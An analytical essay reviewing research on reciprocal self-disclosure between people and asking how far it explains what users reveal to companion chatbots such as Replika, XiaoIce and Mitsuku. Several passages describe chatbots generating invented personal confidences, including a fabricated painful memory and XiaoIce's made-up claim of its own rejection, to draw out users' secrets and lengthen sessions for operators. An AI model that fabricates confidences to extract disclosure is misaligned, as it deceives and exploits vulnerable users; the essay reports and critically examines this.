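# Reciprocal self-disclosure and companion chatbots: how far the model of human rapport explains what users reveal

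## How people come to confide in each other, and what a companion chatbot is

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information about oneself, whether facts, opinions or feelings. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s as one of the main ways strangers become friends and friends become close. More recently, people have begun to confide in companion chatbots, which are conversational programs offered or used as friends, partners or confidants. Some users tell them a great deal. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, describe users of one such program, Replika, who had given it secrets they had shared with no other person. The programs also produce what look like confidences of their own, so the exchange looks like two people getting to know each other. To judge how far the resemblance goes, we need a fairly exact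 account of how people do this, and psychologists do not entirely agree on one.

Researchers often measure self-disclosure by its breadth, which is the range of topics a person discloses, and its depth, which is how private the disclosures are. A colleague who chats about football, holidays and house prices has disclosed broadly but not at all deeply. A passenger who tells the stranger in the next seat only about a divorce has disclosed deeply on a single topic.

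### Social penetration theory

The best-known account is social penetration theory, which the American psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. It is usually explained by comparing a person to an onion. The outer skin holds what anybody could find out, such as the person's job, home town and taste in music. The next layers hold attitudes and opinions, such as views on politics or on how to bring up children. Deeper layers hold feelings that only friends hear about, and the centre holds fears and a private self-image that the person may never have put into words. A relationship deepens as two people let each other through these layers.

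Altman and Taylor divided the development of a relationship into four stages. In the orientation stage, people make small talk and are polite. In the exploratory affective stage, they start giving opinions on moderately personal matters, and many friendships never go further. Close friends and lovers reach the affective stage, where they discuss private things and can criticise each other without ending the relationship. By the stable stage, each knows the other well enough to predict how they will react.

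Two people come to confide more in each other by weighing the likely rewards against the risks. Confiding may bring sympathy, relief, good advice or just the pleasure of company, but it may also embarrass the speaker or give the listener something to laugh at or pass on. After each exchange, both people consider how it went and how a slightly riskier one might go, and they continue if they expect it to go well.

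This estimate also suggests why breadth grows before depth. Raising a new topic at the same shallow level carries little risk, and it lets the speaker test the listener. Someone who looks bored during a story about a sister's wedding will probably respond poorly to one about her illness. EBSCO's reference article *Self-disclosure* gives the example of two people who meet through a shared interest in music, discover other things in common, and only later confide in each other and help with each other's problems. Altman and Taylor expected the early steps to go quickly and the later ones much more slowly, which would make sense if each further layer puts more at stake.

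Many people do not follow the schedule. EBSCO describes "low revealers", who never reach the personal layers and whose friendships stall, and "high revealers", who tell too much to anyone. Revealing too much too soon tends to make the other person withdraw rather than reciprocate. Confiding in strangers is the other familiar exception, with its own explanations.

Relationships can also become less close. Altman and Taylor called this de-penetration and expected it to reverse the way closeness develops, with people first giving up their most private subjects and then narrowing their range of topics. But in a 1984 study of couples, Tolstedt and Stokes found that as intimacy declined, breadth fell while depth rose. Unhappy couples talked about fewer things, and what they did discuss was intimate and mostly unpleasant. Depth alone is therefore a poor sign that two people are close, which matters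 when researchers infer a bond from the number of intimate statements.

### Reciprocity and the reasons for it

Reciprocity means that people answer a disclosure with their own, usually of similar depth. Sidney Jourard, the psychologist who introduced the term "self-disclosure", used "dyadic effect" to describe how one person's disclosure in a pair, or dyad, makes the other's more likely. Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2013), in *From Perception to Behavior*, rank reciprocity among the most frequently observed norms of disclosure.

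Psychologists have offered several reasons why people return confidences. One is a social norm: people feel they owe a confidence in return for one they receive, and holding back is uncomfortable. Another is liking. People take a confidence as a sign that the speaker likes them, and they open up to those who like them. The third is trust. A speaker who confides gives the listener some power to hurt them, and a listener who confides in return gives the speaker the same power. EBSCO describes this as balance, since each now knows something comparable about the other.

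These explanations usually make the same prediction, so researchers rarely need to choose between them, but they require different things of the partner. A norm could lead someone to reciprocate a disclosure from a person they dislike and distrust. The liking explanation requires only that they believe the partner means well. The trust explanation requires the most, because the partner's disclosure can restore the balance only if it really makes the partner vulnerable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting strangers*, connect the last two explanations by treating liking as the step between reciprocal disclosure and trust among strangers who meet online.

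People feel obliged to answer one confidence with another right away mainly when they are first getting to know each other. Altman argued that old friends can stop matching confidences turn by turn because they already trust each other and know that the roles will reverse another time.

### The Fast Friends experiment

For a long time, most evidence about disclosure and closeness was correlational. Close couples disclose more, but researchers could not randomly assign people to be close. Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) addressed this problem in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* with a laboratory method that makes strangers feel close. The strangers take turns answering increasingly intimate questions, in what other researchers now call the Fast Friends procedure.

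They ran their first study during an ordinary session of a large psychology course, with fifty pairs of students who did not know each other. Each pair received an envelope with three sets of twelve slips and spent fifteen minutes on each set. One student read a slip aloud and answered it, then the other answered it, and they swapped roles for the next slip. An early question was whom in the world the student would most like as a dinner guest. The second set included questions about the student's most treasured and most terrible memories, and the third included one about when the student had last cried in front of someone. Other pairs followed the same routine with 36 small-talk questions, on topics such as last Halloween, digital watches and the merits of artificial Christmas trees.

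Afterwards the students rated their closeness to their partner. On one scale they chose among seven pictures of two circles, labelled "self" and "other", with different degrees of overlap. They also answered two questions about how close the relationship was compared with other relationships. On the combined seven-point measure, the intimate-question pairs averaged 4.06 and the small-talk pairs 3.25. The difference is 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology study.

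Two follow-up studies varied other parts of the procedure. Neither matching partners who agreed on important issues nor telling partners they would like each other made a detectable difference. Telling students that the goal was to become close also had no overall effect, which counts against the suspicion that they were just reporting what the experimenters wanted.

For comparison with the 4.06, students in the closeness procedure averaged 3.82 on the circles across the three studies, and another sample from the same university averaged 4.65 when rating the closest relationship in their lives. Aron and colleagues calculated that the rating after forty-five minutes with a stranger was higher than about 30 per cent of students gave their closest relationship, though they acknowledged that people may use the scale differently in a laboratory. On whether the closeness was real, they answered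 "Yes and no". The feeling seemed similar, but loyalty, dependence and commitment presumably take longer. Seven weeks after the third study, 57 per cent of the 58 pairs they could follow up had talked again at least once. There was no control group for that figure, and classmates might have talked again anyway.

The experiment does not prove that reciprocal disclosure creates closeness, though people often cite it as proof. Both groups took turns and answered every question, so reciprocity was the same in each and the difference was in the content. Some of the intimate slips told students to say what they liked about their partner, and the last one had them share a personal problem and ask the partner to reflect back how they seemed to feel. These instructions called for kindness and attention as much as disclosure. The experiment is also limited as a guide to chatbots because the slips dictated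 what people revealed, and closeness was the outcome. It therefore provides little evidence about what makes people reveal things without being told to.

Experimenters later added a group of strangers who chatted about whatever they liked. That group ended up almost as close as the one given the intimate questions, so the script is one of several ways to become close. *Gender-specific interpersonal neural synchronization during same-gender closeness-building interactions among strangers*, a more recent study that used the same kind of question sets, tracked the ratings set by set. Among 124 participants, the depth of disclosure rose at every step from small talk to the third set, and closeness rose at every step except between the first and second sets. This is consistent with a gradual deepening, but time together increased along with the intimacy of the questions, and the ratings cannot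 separate the two. Researchers have since also run the procedure with machine-written answers.

### Taking turns

In *Taking turns*, Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013) varied turn-taking, which the original experiment had held constant. They gave pairs of strangers a structured disclosure task in two rounds. Some pairs took turns asking and answering questions in both rounds. In the other pairs, one person disclosed while the other only listened, and they swapped roles for the second round.

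After the first round, the turn-takers reported more liking, closeness, similarity and enjoyment. This is unsurprising, since half of the people in the other group had not yet said anything about themselves. But the turn-takers still gave higher ratings after the second round, when everyone had both disclosed and listened. Evidently it also mattered that each disclosure came soon after the other person's. In a 2015 follow-up, *The benefits of turn-taking reciprocal self-disclosure in get-acquainted interactions*, turn-taking pairs again reported more attraction than pairs in which one person disclosed in the first round and the other in the second, especially after the first round.

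The follow-up examined three possible reasons why the order matters: enjoyment, the sense that the partner likes one, and the partner's responsiveness, which means replying so that the speaker feels understood, validated and cared for. A person picks up all three from how the partner reacts. A listener who has been told not to talk about themselves has fewer ways to show that they have taken in what the speaker said than one who can respond to it on the next turn.

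These experiments mostly involve people who can see or hear each other, whereas chatbots work largely by text. In *Not such fast friends?*, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) assigned 286 pairs of strangers to intimate conversation or small talk, either in person or by texting. Intimate conversation produced more connection than small talk, and talking in person produced more than texting. Yet Jiang and colleagues had set out to explain why people disclose more intimately by text than face to face. Together, the two papers suggest that people can reveal more through a medium that leaves them feeling less close. How much someone reveals and how close they feel are separate outcomes, so an explanation of one need not explain the other.

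### The listener's response

In 1988, Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver made responsiveness central to what psychologists now call the intimacy process model. As Smith and colleagues summarise it, one person discloses something about themselves, the other responds, and closeness grows if the response leaves the discloser feeling understood, validated and cared for. Because closeness depends on how the discloser perceives the response, a sympathetic reply that comes across as indifferent does not increase it. Under the model, the listener need not disclose anything in return. A good question, or an accurate remark about why something hurt, may be enough.

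This departs from a simple reading of reciprocity, in which what matters is that the listener confides something too. In practice the two are hard to separate, because confiding in return is one way of being responsive. The 2023 article *Reciprocal Self-Disclosure* examines this overlap. It finds that people with a similar experience hesitate to mention it for fear of drawing attention away from the person who spoke first, but that person feels validated, understood and cared for when they do. EBSCO's article blurs the distinction further. When someone admits to being afraid of failing at a goal, it counts both admitting a similar fear and showing an understanding of the fear as reciprocal, although only admitting a similar fear meets the stricter definition.

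Disclosure and responsiveness both seem to matter for intimacy, to degrees that vary from person to person. When Jean-Philippe Laurenceau and colleagues had married couples record their daily interactions in diaries, the wives' sense of intimacy depended more on how responsive their husbands seemed, and the husbands' depended more on disclosure itself.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Ruth, who drives a school bus, and Owen, who fits kitchens, are strangers who sit together on the first evening of a first-aid course. They talk about their early starts and the awful parking, and either could have said any of it to the whole room.

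During the break, Owen says he is thinking of giving up the business because he has stopped enjoying it. Ruth tells him that she nearly left her own job last winter, and that she is surprised to find she misses the children in the holidays. She could have said only that kitchens must pay well. Each has now shared an opinion and a feeling and seen the other treat them decently.

The following week Ruth explains why she signed up. Her brother had a seizure at her table, and she stood there and did nothing until a neighbour came in. She has not told her family that she froze. If Owen makes a joke, she will probably stick to small talk about things like parking for the rest of the course. If he tells her that he once froze in the same way, he has matched her disclosure with his own, which completes the dyadic effect. Suppose instead that he has no such story, but asks whether she keeps going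 over those minutes and listens when she says yes. On a strict reading of reciprocity he still owes her a disclosure, but on Reis and Shaver's model the important part is his responsiveness, which he has already shown.

### Five conditions of human confiding

Altman and Taylor, Jourard, and Reis and Shaver disagree about what drives the process, but they all assume the same kind of situation. None of them listed its conditions, so the following five summarize what their accounts assume when two people like Ruth and Owen come to confide in each other.

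1. Each party has something true to tell. Owen's story about freezing helps Ruth because it happened. If she later learned that he had made it up to keep her talking, she would think differently about the whole evening.

2. Telling it carries a cost. The speaker risks ridicule, rejection or gossip. Without that risk a confidence would not be much of a sign of trust, and there would be little reason to start with the parking.

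3. Each chooses whom to tell. Ruth told Owen and not the room. Smith and colleagues note that being chosen by someone selective is especially rewarding, and part of the pleasure of a new friendship is not knowing beforehand whether the other person will choose back.

4. Each step depends on how the last confidence was treated. This is Altman and Taylor's forecast of rewards and costs, and it is also where responsiveness enters, since a poor response ends the sequence or sends it backwards.

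5. The one who hears it is the one who keeps it. Ruth has to judge one man's discretion. Owen might still gossip, but then the leak runs through the person she judged. EBSCO touches on this when it observes that friends of someone who confides indiscriminately start to worry about their own secrets.

People confide even when some of these conditions are missing. Patients tell therapists about their lives without expecting the therapists to confide in return, and diarists write to nobody. The list describes mutual confiding between equals, the case the theories were built on, and one condition can be missing while the others hold.

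### How a companion chatbot works

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a conversational program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their words back into questions. Even so, some users felt that it understood them. Current companion chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then adjust these models using human feedback.

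A language model by itself has no name or character. The operator, meaning the company that runs the chatbot and stores the conversations, supplies a persona. This is the character the chatbot presents, with its name, history and professed feelings. The persona is typically a set of written instructions, for example that the chatbot is called Nell, is warm and a little shy, and grew up by the sea. On many services, users write part of the persona themselves.

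Suppose a user types that they slept badly. The operator's software combines that line with the persona instructions, the recent conversation and any saved notes about the user, such as an upcoming job interview. The model then continues the combined text with a probable reply, which may well mention the interview. If the user asks the chatbot's persona, Nell, about her childhood, the model produces a seaside memory by the same process. Some of the details may come from the instructions. The model generates the rest on the spot, and unless the software saves them, it may describe a different childhood next month.

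Stored memory makes the chatbot seem to know the user over time. This memory is kept outside the language model, and Smith and colleagues point out that the user's messages do not change the model itself. They judged the memory poor in mid-2025, when Replika users complained of having to repeat their names and interests. Smith and colleagues expected it to get better as the technology improved.

The operator decides how these parts fit together and can rewrite the persona or replace the underlying model. It also has commercial reasons to keep the conversation going. Some operators charge a subscription for longer or more complex conversations. Microsoft, which developed the chatbot XiaoIce, measured its success by the average number of conversational turns per session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth.

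## The view that a chatbot's own disclosures draw out the user's

The most direct explanation of what users tell companion chatbots is that they return a chatbot's disclosures as they would a person's. The persona mentions something personal, the user feels obliged to share something personal in return, and the exchange begins much as it did between Ruth and Owen. If this is right, an operator can get people talking with little effort by writing some personal details into the persona.

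Defenders of this view often merge two claims. One is that users match the chatbot, meaning they reveal more, or something more private, just after it has disclosed something. The other is that both sides deepen together, with each disclosure leading to a slightly more private one from the other side, as social penetration theory describes. Matching can happen without deepening. For a month, a user might respond to each feeling the chatbot states with one of their own, yet reveal nothing more private at the end than on the first evening. Most of the experiments test matching, so they support deepening less strongly than they may seem to.

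### Why anyone would return a confidence to a machine

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. Nass and his colleagues repeated experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. In a test of politeness, people rated a computer they had worked with more kindly when that computer prompted them for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings.

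Researchers call this account "computers as social actors". Lee (2021), in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, writes that people apply the norms of human relationships to computer agents "mindlessly", meaning without reflection. Smith and colleagues attribute this to brains that evolved to put social signals first and so see social motives in anything that behaves like a person. They also describe a model in which users first react to a chatbot automatically, much as they would to a human, and then reflect that it is a program. This reflection can weaken the feeling of connection, though lonely people may skip it.

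The view that a chatbot's disclosures draw out the user's is strongest if people return confidences because of a social norm, since that habit could operate with anything that takes turns and uses words. The trust explanation hardly applies, because a chatbot that confides in a user gives the user no power to hurt it. The norm explanation predicts that people will return a chatbot's confidences even when they know it is a machine.

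Youngme Moon tested this view in experiments published in 2000. People answered personal questions on a desktop computer, and for some of them the computer first offered facts about itself. For example, before asking about the user's biggest disappointment in life, it said that it could run at speeds most users never needed, so it rarely got used to its full potential. People who received such facts gave more intimate answers than those who received only the questions. Moon also found that people revealed more when the questions became intimate gradually.

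The result is striking because the computer's disclosures were so weak. Nobody could have mistaken a remark about processor speed for a confidence between friends. The computer's disclosures were at least true, unlike those of later chatbots.

### From processor speed to a painful memory

Later designers moved towards more intimate, invented disclosures. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Dialoging Resonance*, sorted these into three levels, loosely following Altman and Taylor's layers. In a factual disclosure, the chatbot might say that it remembers watching *Titanic*. In a cognitive one, it gives an opinion or preference, such as saying that online shopping is a good idea because it is safer. An emotional one adds a feeling, such as saying that good films relax it after a long day's work or that horror films scare it.

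A persona can also have a whole invented past. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) had a language model write characters who had already been through problems like the user's. One was a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had eagerly sought work in AI research but found that nearly every job required a further degree or experience the character lacked.

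Suppose a user tells Nell, the seaside persona from the previous section, that they have a work review on Friday. Nell could disclose a fact (she has had reviews too), a preference (she likes to get bad news early in the day) or a feeling (these meetings make her sick with nerves). An invented painful memory is at the far end of the range. She might say that after her first review she sat crying in the car park, then rang her mother and said it had gone well. The model generates this memory in the same way as the fact, the preference and the feeling.

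Users do not necessarily object to the fiction. Lee cites an experiment by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues in which virtual counsellors told human life stories either as their own or as somebody else's. Users may have been more engaged when the stories were in the first person. They knew from the start that they were talking to a virtual agent, but did not report feeling deceived. Similarly, Smith and colleagues describe users of Replika as knowing that the program cannot make genuine disclosures but still feeling connected to it.

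### Whether users match the chatbot

Liang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of matching. They recruited 372 self-described film lovers online and randomly assigned each to one of four versions of a chatbot. Each participant talked to it about films and the COVID-19 pandemic for roughly half an hour in total. The first version gave only facts about itself, the second added opinions, and the third added feelings. The fourth, adaptive version began with facts and moved to a higher level only after the user had done so. All four covered the same subtopics. A text classifier then labelled each user reply as factual, cognitive, emotional or no disclosure.

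Users' replies shifted with the chatbot's level of disclosure. In the film conversations, people gave opinions and feelings more often after the chatbot had done so than after it had stated a fact. In the pandemic conversations, users disclosed more at the higher levels with each step up by the chatbot, from fact to opinion to feeling. Their replies also got longer, averaging 9.72 words after a fact about the chatbot, 11.48 after an opinion and 12.36 after a feeling, although the last two averages did not differ reliably. Some people wanted the chatbot to talk about itself, and one participant in the facts-only group complained that it had no opinions of its own.

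"Matching" overstates the effect, though, because the most common level among users' replies was usually one or two below the chatbot's. When the chatbot stated a feeling, users tended to reply with an opinion or a bare fact. An exclamation mark or an emoji was also enough for a reply to count as emotional, so a user could answer an effusive chatbot with a friendly "wow!" and be counted without having confided anything. The statistical tests treated each turn as a separate observation, even though many turns came from the same person, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

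Researchers wrote templates for most of the disclosures in that experiment. A large language model can tailor its disclosures to the user, and Oh and colleagues tested whether that helps in a June 2026 study. A chatbot first asked people about a worry related to work or careers. One group then chose one of five personas to talk to, each with an invented history of the same worry. A second group talked to a chatbot that made generic disclosures, such as saying it had felt that way too, and a third talked to a chatbot with no persona. The analysis covered 170 people.

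People felt more rapport with the matched persona than with either of the other chatbots, and generic disclosure added little. Oh and colleagues also had a language model score the depth of disclosure in each turn. They then compared how often users disclosed something deep right after the chatbot had with how often they did so after its other turns.

| Chatbot | Deep user replies after a deep chatbot disclosure | Deep user replies after other chatbot turns |
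|---|---|---|
| Matched persona | 62.0% | 24.9% |
| Generic disclosure | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| No persona | too few cases | 37.7% |

Users followed the chatbot's deep disclosures with deep disclosures of their own when it had a matched persona, but not when it had a generic one. This is the best recent evidence for matching, and it suggests that the chatbot's disclosures have to relate to the user's own problem.

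But the 24.9 per cent figure weakens the conclusion that the matched persona got more out of people, because when it was not confiding, its users opened up less often than people whose chatbot had no persona. On these figures, it would have to confide in more than about a third of its turns to draw out more deep disclosure overall than the chatbot without a persona, and in about half of them to beat the generic one. The persona's stories may have affected the timing of users' disclosures more than the amount.

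It is also unclear whether the persona's disclosures prompted the user's or the reverse. The persona had a relevant story to tell only because the user had already described the worry, and nobody randomised which of the persona's turns within a conversation contained a disclosure. A user halfway through a painful account is likely to get a painful story back and then continue, which alone would produce a high figure in the first column. Oh and colleagues add that choosing the persona may itself have made people feel closer to it.

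*From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, August 2026) found that people disclosed less to a robot that disclosed more. Fifty people sorted plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside an industrial robot arm, which made small talk using a language model. Half of them worked with a robot that revealed little about itself. For the other half, the software added fictional experiences, including things that other people had supposedly told the robot. About 46 per cent of this second robot's utterances disclosed something, against 17 per cent for the first. People spoke about as many words to either robot, but what they said to the second was less personal.

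The interviews suggest some reasons. One participant heard the robot repeat what others had told it, expected it to repeat their words too, and "didn't say anything afterwards". People also hold back from human gossips, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens when a machine shares something only about itself. Another participant, who had the less forthcoming robot, saw no point in answering when asked for a favourite colour, because the robot could not have one. Pineda and colleagues also suspect that personal talk seemed out of place coming from a machine obviously built for factory work.

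A defender of the reciprocity view could fairly reply that a robot arm is nothing like a companion with a name and a sympathetic manner, but this reply gives up part of the original theory. Moon's participants opened up to a desktop computer, which looks no more like a person than a robot arm does. If people reciprocate a machine's disclosures out of habit, the machine's shape should not matter so much. Familiarity may matter too, since participants who had worked with robots before reported disclosing especially little to the more talkative one. Perhaps people gradually unlearn the habit, although a sample of 50 is weak evidence for this.

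Prompting people drew out much more disclosure than confiding in them did. People disclosed more when responding to something the robot had said than when speaking unprompted, and in the statistical model this effect was more than three times the size of the difference between the two robots. Prompting also narrowed that difference, so people still answered the more talkative robot even though they volunteered little to it.

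### Whether both sides deepen together

A half-hour conversation cannot show much about how disclosure deepens over time, so later papers often cite a three-week experiment that Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues published in 2020. Lee's dissertation gives the full results. The participants were 47 university students in Japan, who talked to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger for seven to ten minutes a day. Each conversation began with a journal, in which the chatbot asked about the student's mood and the day's events. Every second day, the conversation ended with two new sensitive questions, such as whether the student had ever experienced abuse.

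Only two of the three groups had small talk in between. In one, the chatbot talked about itself briefly and in general terms, and in the other it described its thoughts, feelings and experiences. The researchers had told the students that they had based the chatbot on a human counsellor, which explained where these could come from. The chatbot disclosed nothing to any group during the journal and the sensitive questions, so any effect of its disclosures on those answers had to carry over from the small talk.

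Some of the effect carried over to the sensitive questions. Raters scored the students' answers from 1 to 3 for how deeply they disclosed information, thoughts and feelings, and both small-talk groups revealed more feeling than the group without small talk. The three groups started out much alike and diverged from around the middle of the study, with the high-disclosure group changing most. That group's sense of intimacy with the chatbot also rose from 4.93 to 5.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with a rise from 4.43 to 4.75 in the group without small talk. One student in the high-disclosure group came close to stating the reciprocity norm, explaining that because the chatbot shared details and thoughts, "it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously".

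This is probably the strongest evidence for the view, but several other results count against it. The groups did not differ reliably in how much personal information they gave when answering the sensitive questions. In the journal, they did not differ in the depth of anything they disclosed, and all of them expressed less feeling as the weeks passed. Trust in the chatbot did not grow significantly in any group.

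The comparison between high and low disclosure matters most, because those two groups differed only in what the chatbot told them about itself. The high-disclosure group wrote longer answers to the sensitive questions but did not reveal reliably more feeling. The clear differences in feeling were with the third group, which had no small talk. One of its members compared the chatbot to a daily survey, and another found it a little impolite. This group may have needed a chatbot that confided in them, or any friendly conversation before the difficult questions may have been enough.

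Even if we take the results at face value, only the students' disclosures became more intimate. The researchers fixed the chatbot's level of disclosure at the start. The chatbot also did not respond to what the students confided, which disappointed some of them. One student in the high-disclosure group had hoped for advice and concluded that the chatbot did not care.

The adaptive chatbot in Liang and colleagues' experiment came closer to mutual deepening, because it became more personal when the user did. However, their turn-by-turn test of matching pooled only the three fixed versions, so it can't show whether the adaptive chatbot and its users prompted each other to become more personal. To get more disclosure, they propose that a chatbot go beyond the level expected of the user instead of just matching it. Between people, revealing too much too soon tends to put the other person off,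 so this approach would depart from the human pattern if it worked with chatbots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, is the largest study with relevant measurements. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, by text or through one of two voices. The researchers assigned some of them a personal topic each day. Several of these topics, such as the ideal dinner guest and the most treasured memory, came directly from the Fast Friends questions. A language model scored how much the users and the chatbot disclosed, using much the same three categories as Lee's raters.

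In the text conversations, the chatbot's level of disclosure was comparable to its users', and Smith and colleagues cite this in their discussion of reciprocal disclosure. We would expect this result equally if the two sides were disclosing more deeply together or if the chatbot were following the user. A language model is built to continue whatever conversation it receives, so a confessional message makes a confessional reply more likely. Equal averages over four weeks do not show who disclosed first, or whether either side was disclosing more by the end. Fang and colleagues also found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence or problematic use, even though the conversations differed.

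Comparing the two voices gives a rough test of whether users were following the chatbot's lead in what they disclosed. The researchers instructed one voice to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, and the other to stay formal and keep emotion out of its answers. People disclosed more information and thoughts to the expressive voice, but they expressed about the same amount of feeling to both.

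## The view that questions and freedom from judgement explain it better

Users may not need a chatbot to confide in them before they confide in it. On a rival account, it is enough that the chatbot asks and that the user does not expect it to think badly of the answer. Suppose the user with a work review on Friday mentions it to Nell, and Nell tells no story about crying in a car park but asks what the user is most afraid of hearing. The question gives the user a reason to say something private, and the user risks little by answering honestly because nobody is there to be disappointed or amused.

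Either mechanism could operate without the other. People in job interviews face plenty of questions while being very afraid of judgement, whereas people writing in a diary are free from judgement without being asked anything.

### Asking and listening

The most direct evidence on the role of questions comes from *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2022), which analysed conversations with Mitsuku, a chatbot later renamed Kuki, whose persona is an 18-year-old from Leeds. In an earlier project, 118 people had talked to Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, for at least five minutes each time. Croes and colleagues picked 60 of these people at random, giving 420 conversations. Coders labelled each statement as a disclosure, a question or neither, and rated the depth of disclosures from 1 (biographical facts) to 3 (things like fears and emotions).

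Questions made up 28 per cent of the chatbot's statements and 21 per cent of the users', and the chatbot asked follow-up questions about twice as often as users did. Users disclosed slightly more than the chatbot, and more intimately. In conversations where the chatbot asked ten more questions per hundred statements, users made roughly five more disclosures per hundred of their own. Deeper questions were also associated with deeper disclosures. The chatbot's own disclosures were not significantly linked to how often users reciprocated or how deeply they disclosed.

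Part of the first result is nearly true by definition, since anyone who answers "Where do you live?" has disclosed something. The analysis also compared whole conversations, so users who opened up may have prompted the follow-up questions, not the reverse. The result for depth is more informative, because people can easily give a shallow answer to a deep question.

The finding about the chatbot's own disclosures is weaker than it looks. Mitsuku mostly revealed things like being a robot girl who lives in Leeds, so users had few deep disclosures to reciprocate. The estimated effect on the depth of users' disclosures was also positive, though not statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot's questions increase disclosure than that its own disclosures have no effect. Croes and colleagues worry that the chatbot's failure to reciprocate may hold the relationship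 back, but this is compatible with the rival view, which is about disclosure rather than closeness.

In 1983 the psychologists Lynn Miller, John Berg and Richard Archer used the term "openers" for people who are unusually good at getting others to talk. They identified openers with a short questionnaire, which asked, for instance, whether people often told the respondent about themselves. High scorers got more out of people who normally disclosed little. Openers are distinguished by their attention and need not confide anything themselves, and Reis and Shaver's intimacy process model does not require the listener to do so either. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a chatbot can work as an opener if it is agreeable and validates what users say. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) cites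 related evidence that, in human conversations, quick signs of attention such as "mm-hmm" and nodding peak just before people move to more personal topics. It also cites evidence that people disclose more to language-model agents that respond with empathy than to ones that keep to facts.

Operators want long conversations, so they have a reason to build openers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, compare XiaoIce's 23 turns per session with an average of 9 for human conversations in their own user study. One component detected bland replies such as "OK" or "go on" and changed the subject, which added about half a turn. The developers averaged the count over one to six months because repeated empty prompts such as "what do you mean?" can inflate it in the short run but leave few people wanting to talk to the chatbot again.

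However, a high turn count does not necessarily mean that users disclosed much, because a conversation of 23 turns counts the same whether it is about a pop singer or a divorce. When Microsoft added software to recognise and respond to users' feelings, the number of turns did not change significantly, although the number of active users in the test rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

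Zhou and colleagues also print parts of one man's conversations with XiaoIce over about two months. In the fourth week he asks whether it has ever been in love, and it replies that this is its little secret. He objects that he has told it his secrets and it should now tell him one, but it refuses. About five weeks later he tells it that a woman has just turned him down. This time the chatbot claims that somebody rejected it that day too, then asks what she said, and he explains. The man clearly expected reciprocity, as the previous section's view predicts, yet he went on confiding after the chatbot had refused it. A single example that the developers chose to show their product at its best can't settle much, but it shows how both views can fit the same user.

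### Confiding in strangers

The second mechanism has a longer history. In a 1908 essay, the German sociologist Georg Simmel observed that people often confess to a passing stranger things they carefully keep from those close to them. The stranger has no stake in their quarrels and will soon leave.

Freedom from consequences is the usual explanation for why a train passenger tells a stranger about a divorce. The main risks of confiding are that the listener will later treat the speaker differently or repeat the story to a mutual friend. Those risks almost disappear if the two will never meet again, so the speaker can confide at once instead of starting with small talk and gradually testing the listener.

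The American psychologist Zick Rubin studied such encounters in airport departure lounges in the 1970s. His experimenters asked travellers for a handwriting sample, but first wrote a few lines about themselves, ranging from bland to very personal. Some travellers wrote intimate things to an experimenter they had met a minute earlier.

Rubin's field studies support the rival view's claim that strangers can quickly disclose intimate things, but they do not show that reciprocity is unnecessary. Travellers tended to write more intimately when the experimenter had done so, which is reciprocity between passing strangers. They held back when the experimenter seemed to have written something very intimate especially for them, perhaps because it made them suspicious.

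### Fear of judgement

A machine might be even safer to confide in than a stranger, because a stranger can look shocked. Chiang and colleagues describe people as weighing the expected rewards of confiding in an artificial agent against the expected drawbacks. Their account keeps this forecast from social penetration theory but leaves out the exchange of confidences.

Some of the best evidence comes from studies of computer forms, which involve no conversation. In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler combined the results of earlier studies and found that people revealed more on these forms than by traditional methods. The effect was strongest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised matters. They suggested that answers seem to "disappear" into the computer. Reciprocity cannot explain this result because the forms contain no self-disclosure to reciprocate.

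Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), tested whether believing that nobody is watching matters when the computer behaves like a sympathetic listener. Participants had a health-screening interview with Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. Ellie began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, then asked about symptoms and finished with more cheerful topics. It could nod, ask people to say more and say it was sorry to hear something. Its replies came from a library of questions and feedback rather than a life story.

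The experimenters told some participants that Ellie was fully automated, and others that it was controlled by a person who could see and hear them from another room. Separately, they varied whether a person actually controlled it. This let them separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of how well the interviewer worked.

People who thought Ellie was automated were less afraid of being judged, scoring 16.54 on the scale against 18.61 for those who thought an operator was controlling her. They also tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether an operator or a computer actually ran the interview had no detectable effect on either measure. One participant who had heard about the operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

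The difference in fear is modest. The paper reports an effect of 0.75 standard deviations, but its standard errors imply about 0.4. Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people but analysed only 154. Most of those excluded had given the wrong answer when asked afterwards who controlled Ellie. Excluding them weakens the protection that random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

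This version of the experiment measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* covers the journal version, in which observers also judged participants more willing to disclose when the participants believed they were speaking only to a computer. In USC Today, Gratch credited both Ellie's rapport with people and their freedom from judgement, but the experiment varied only the freedom from judgement.

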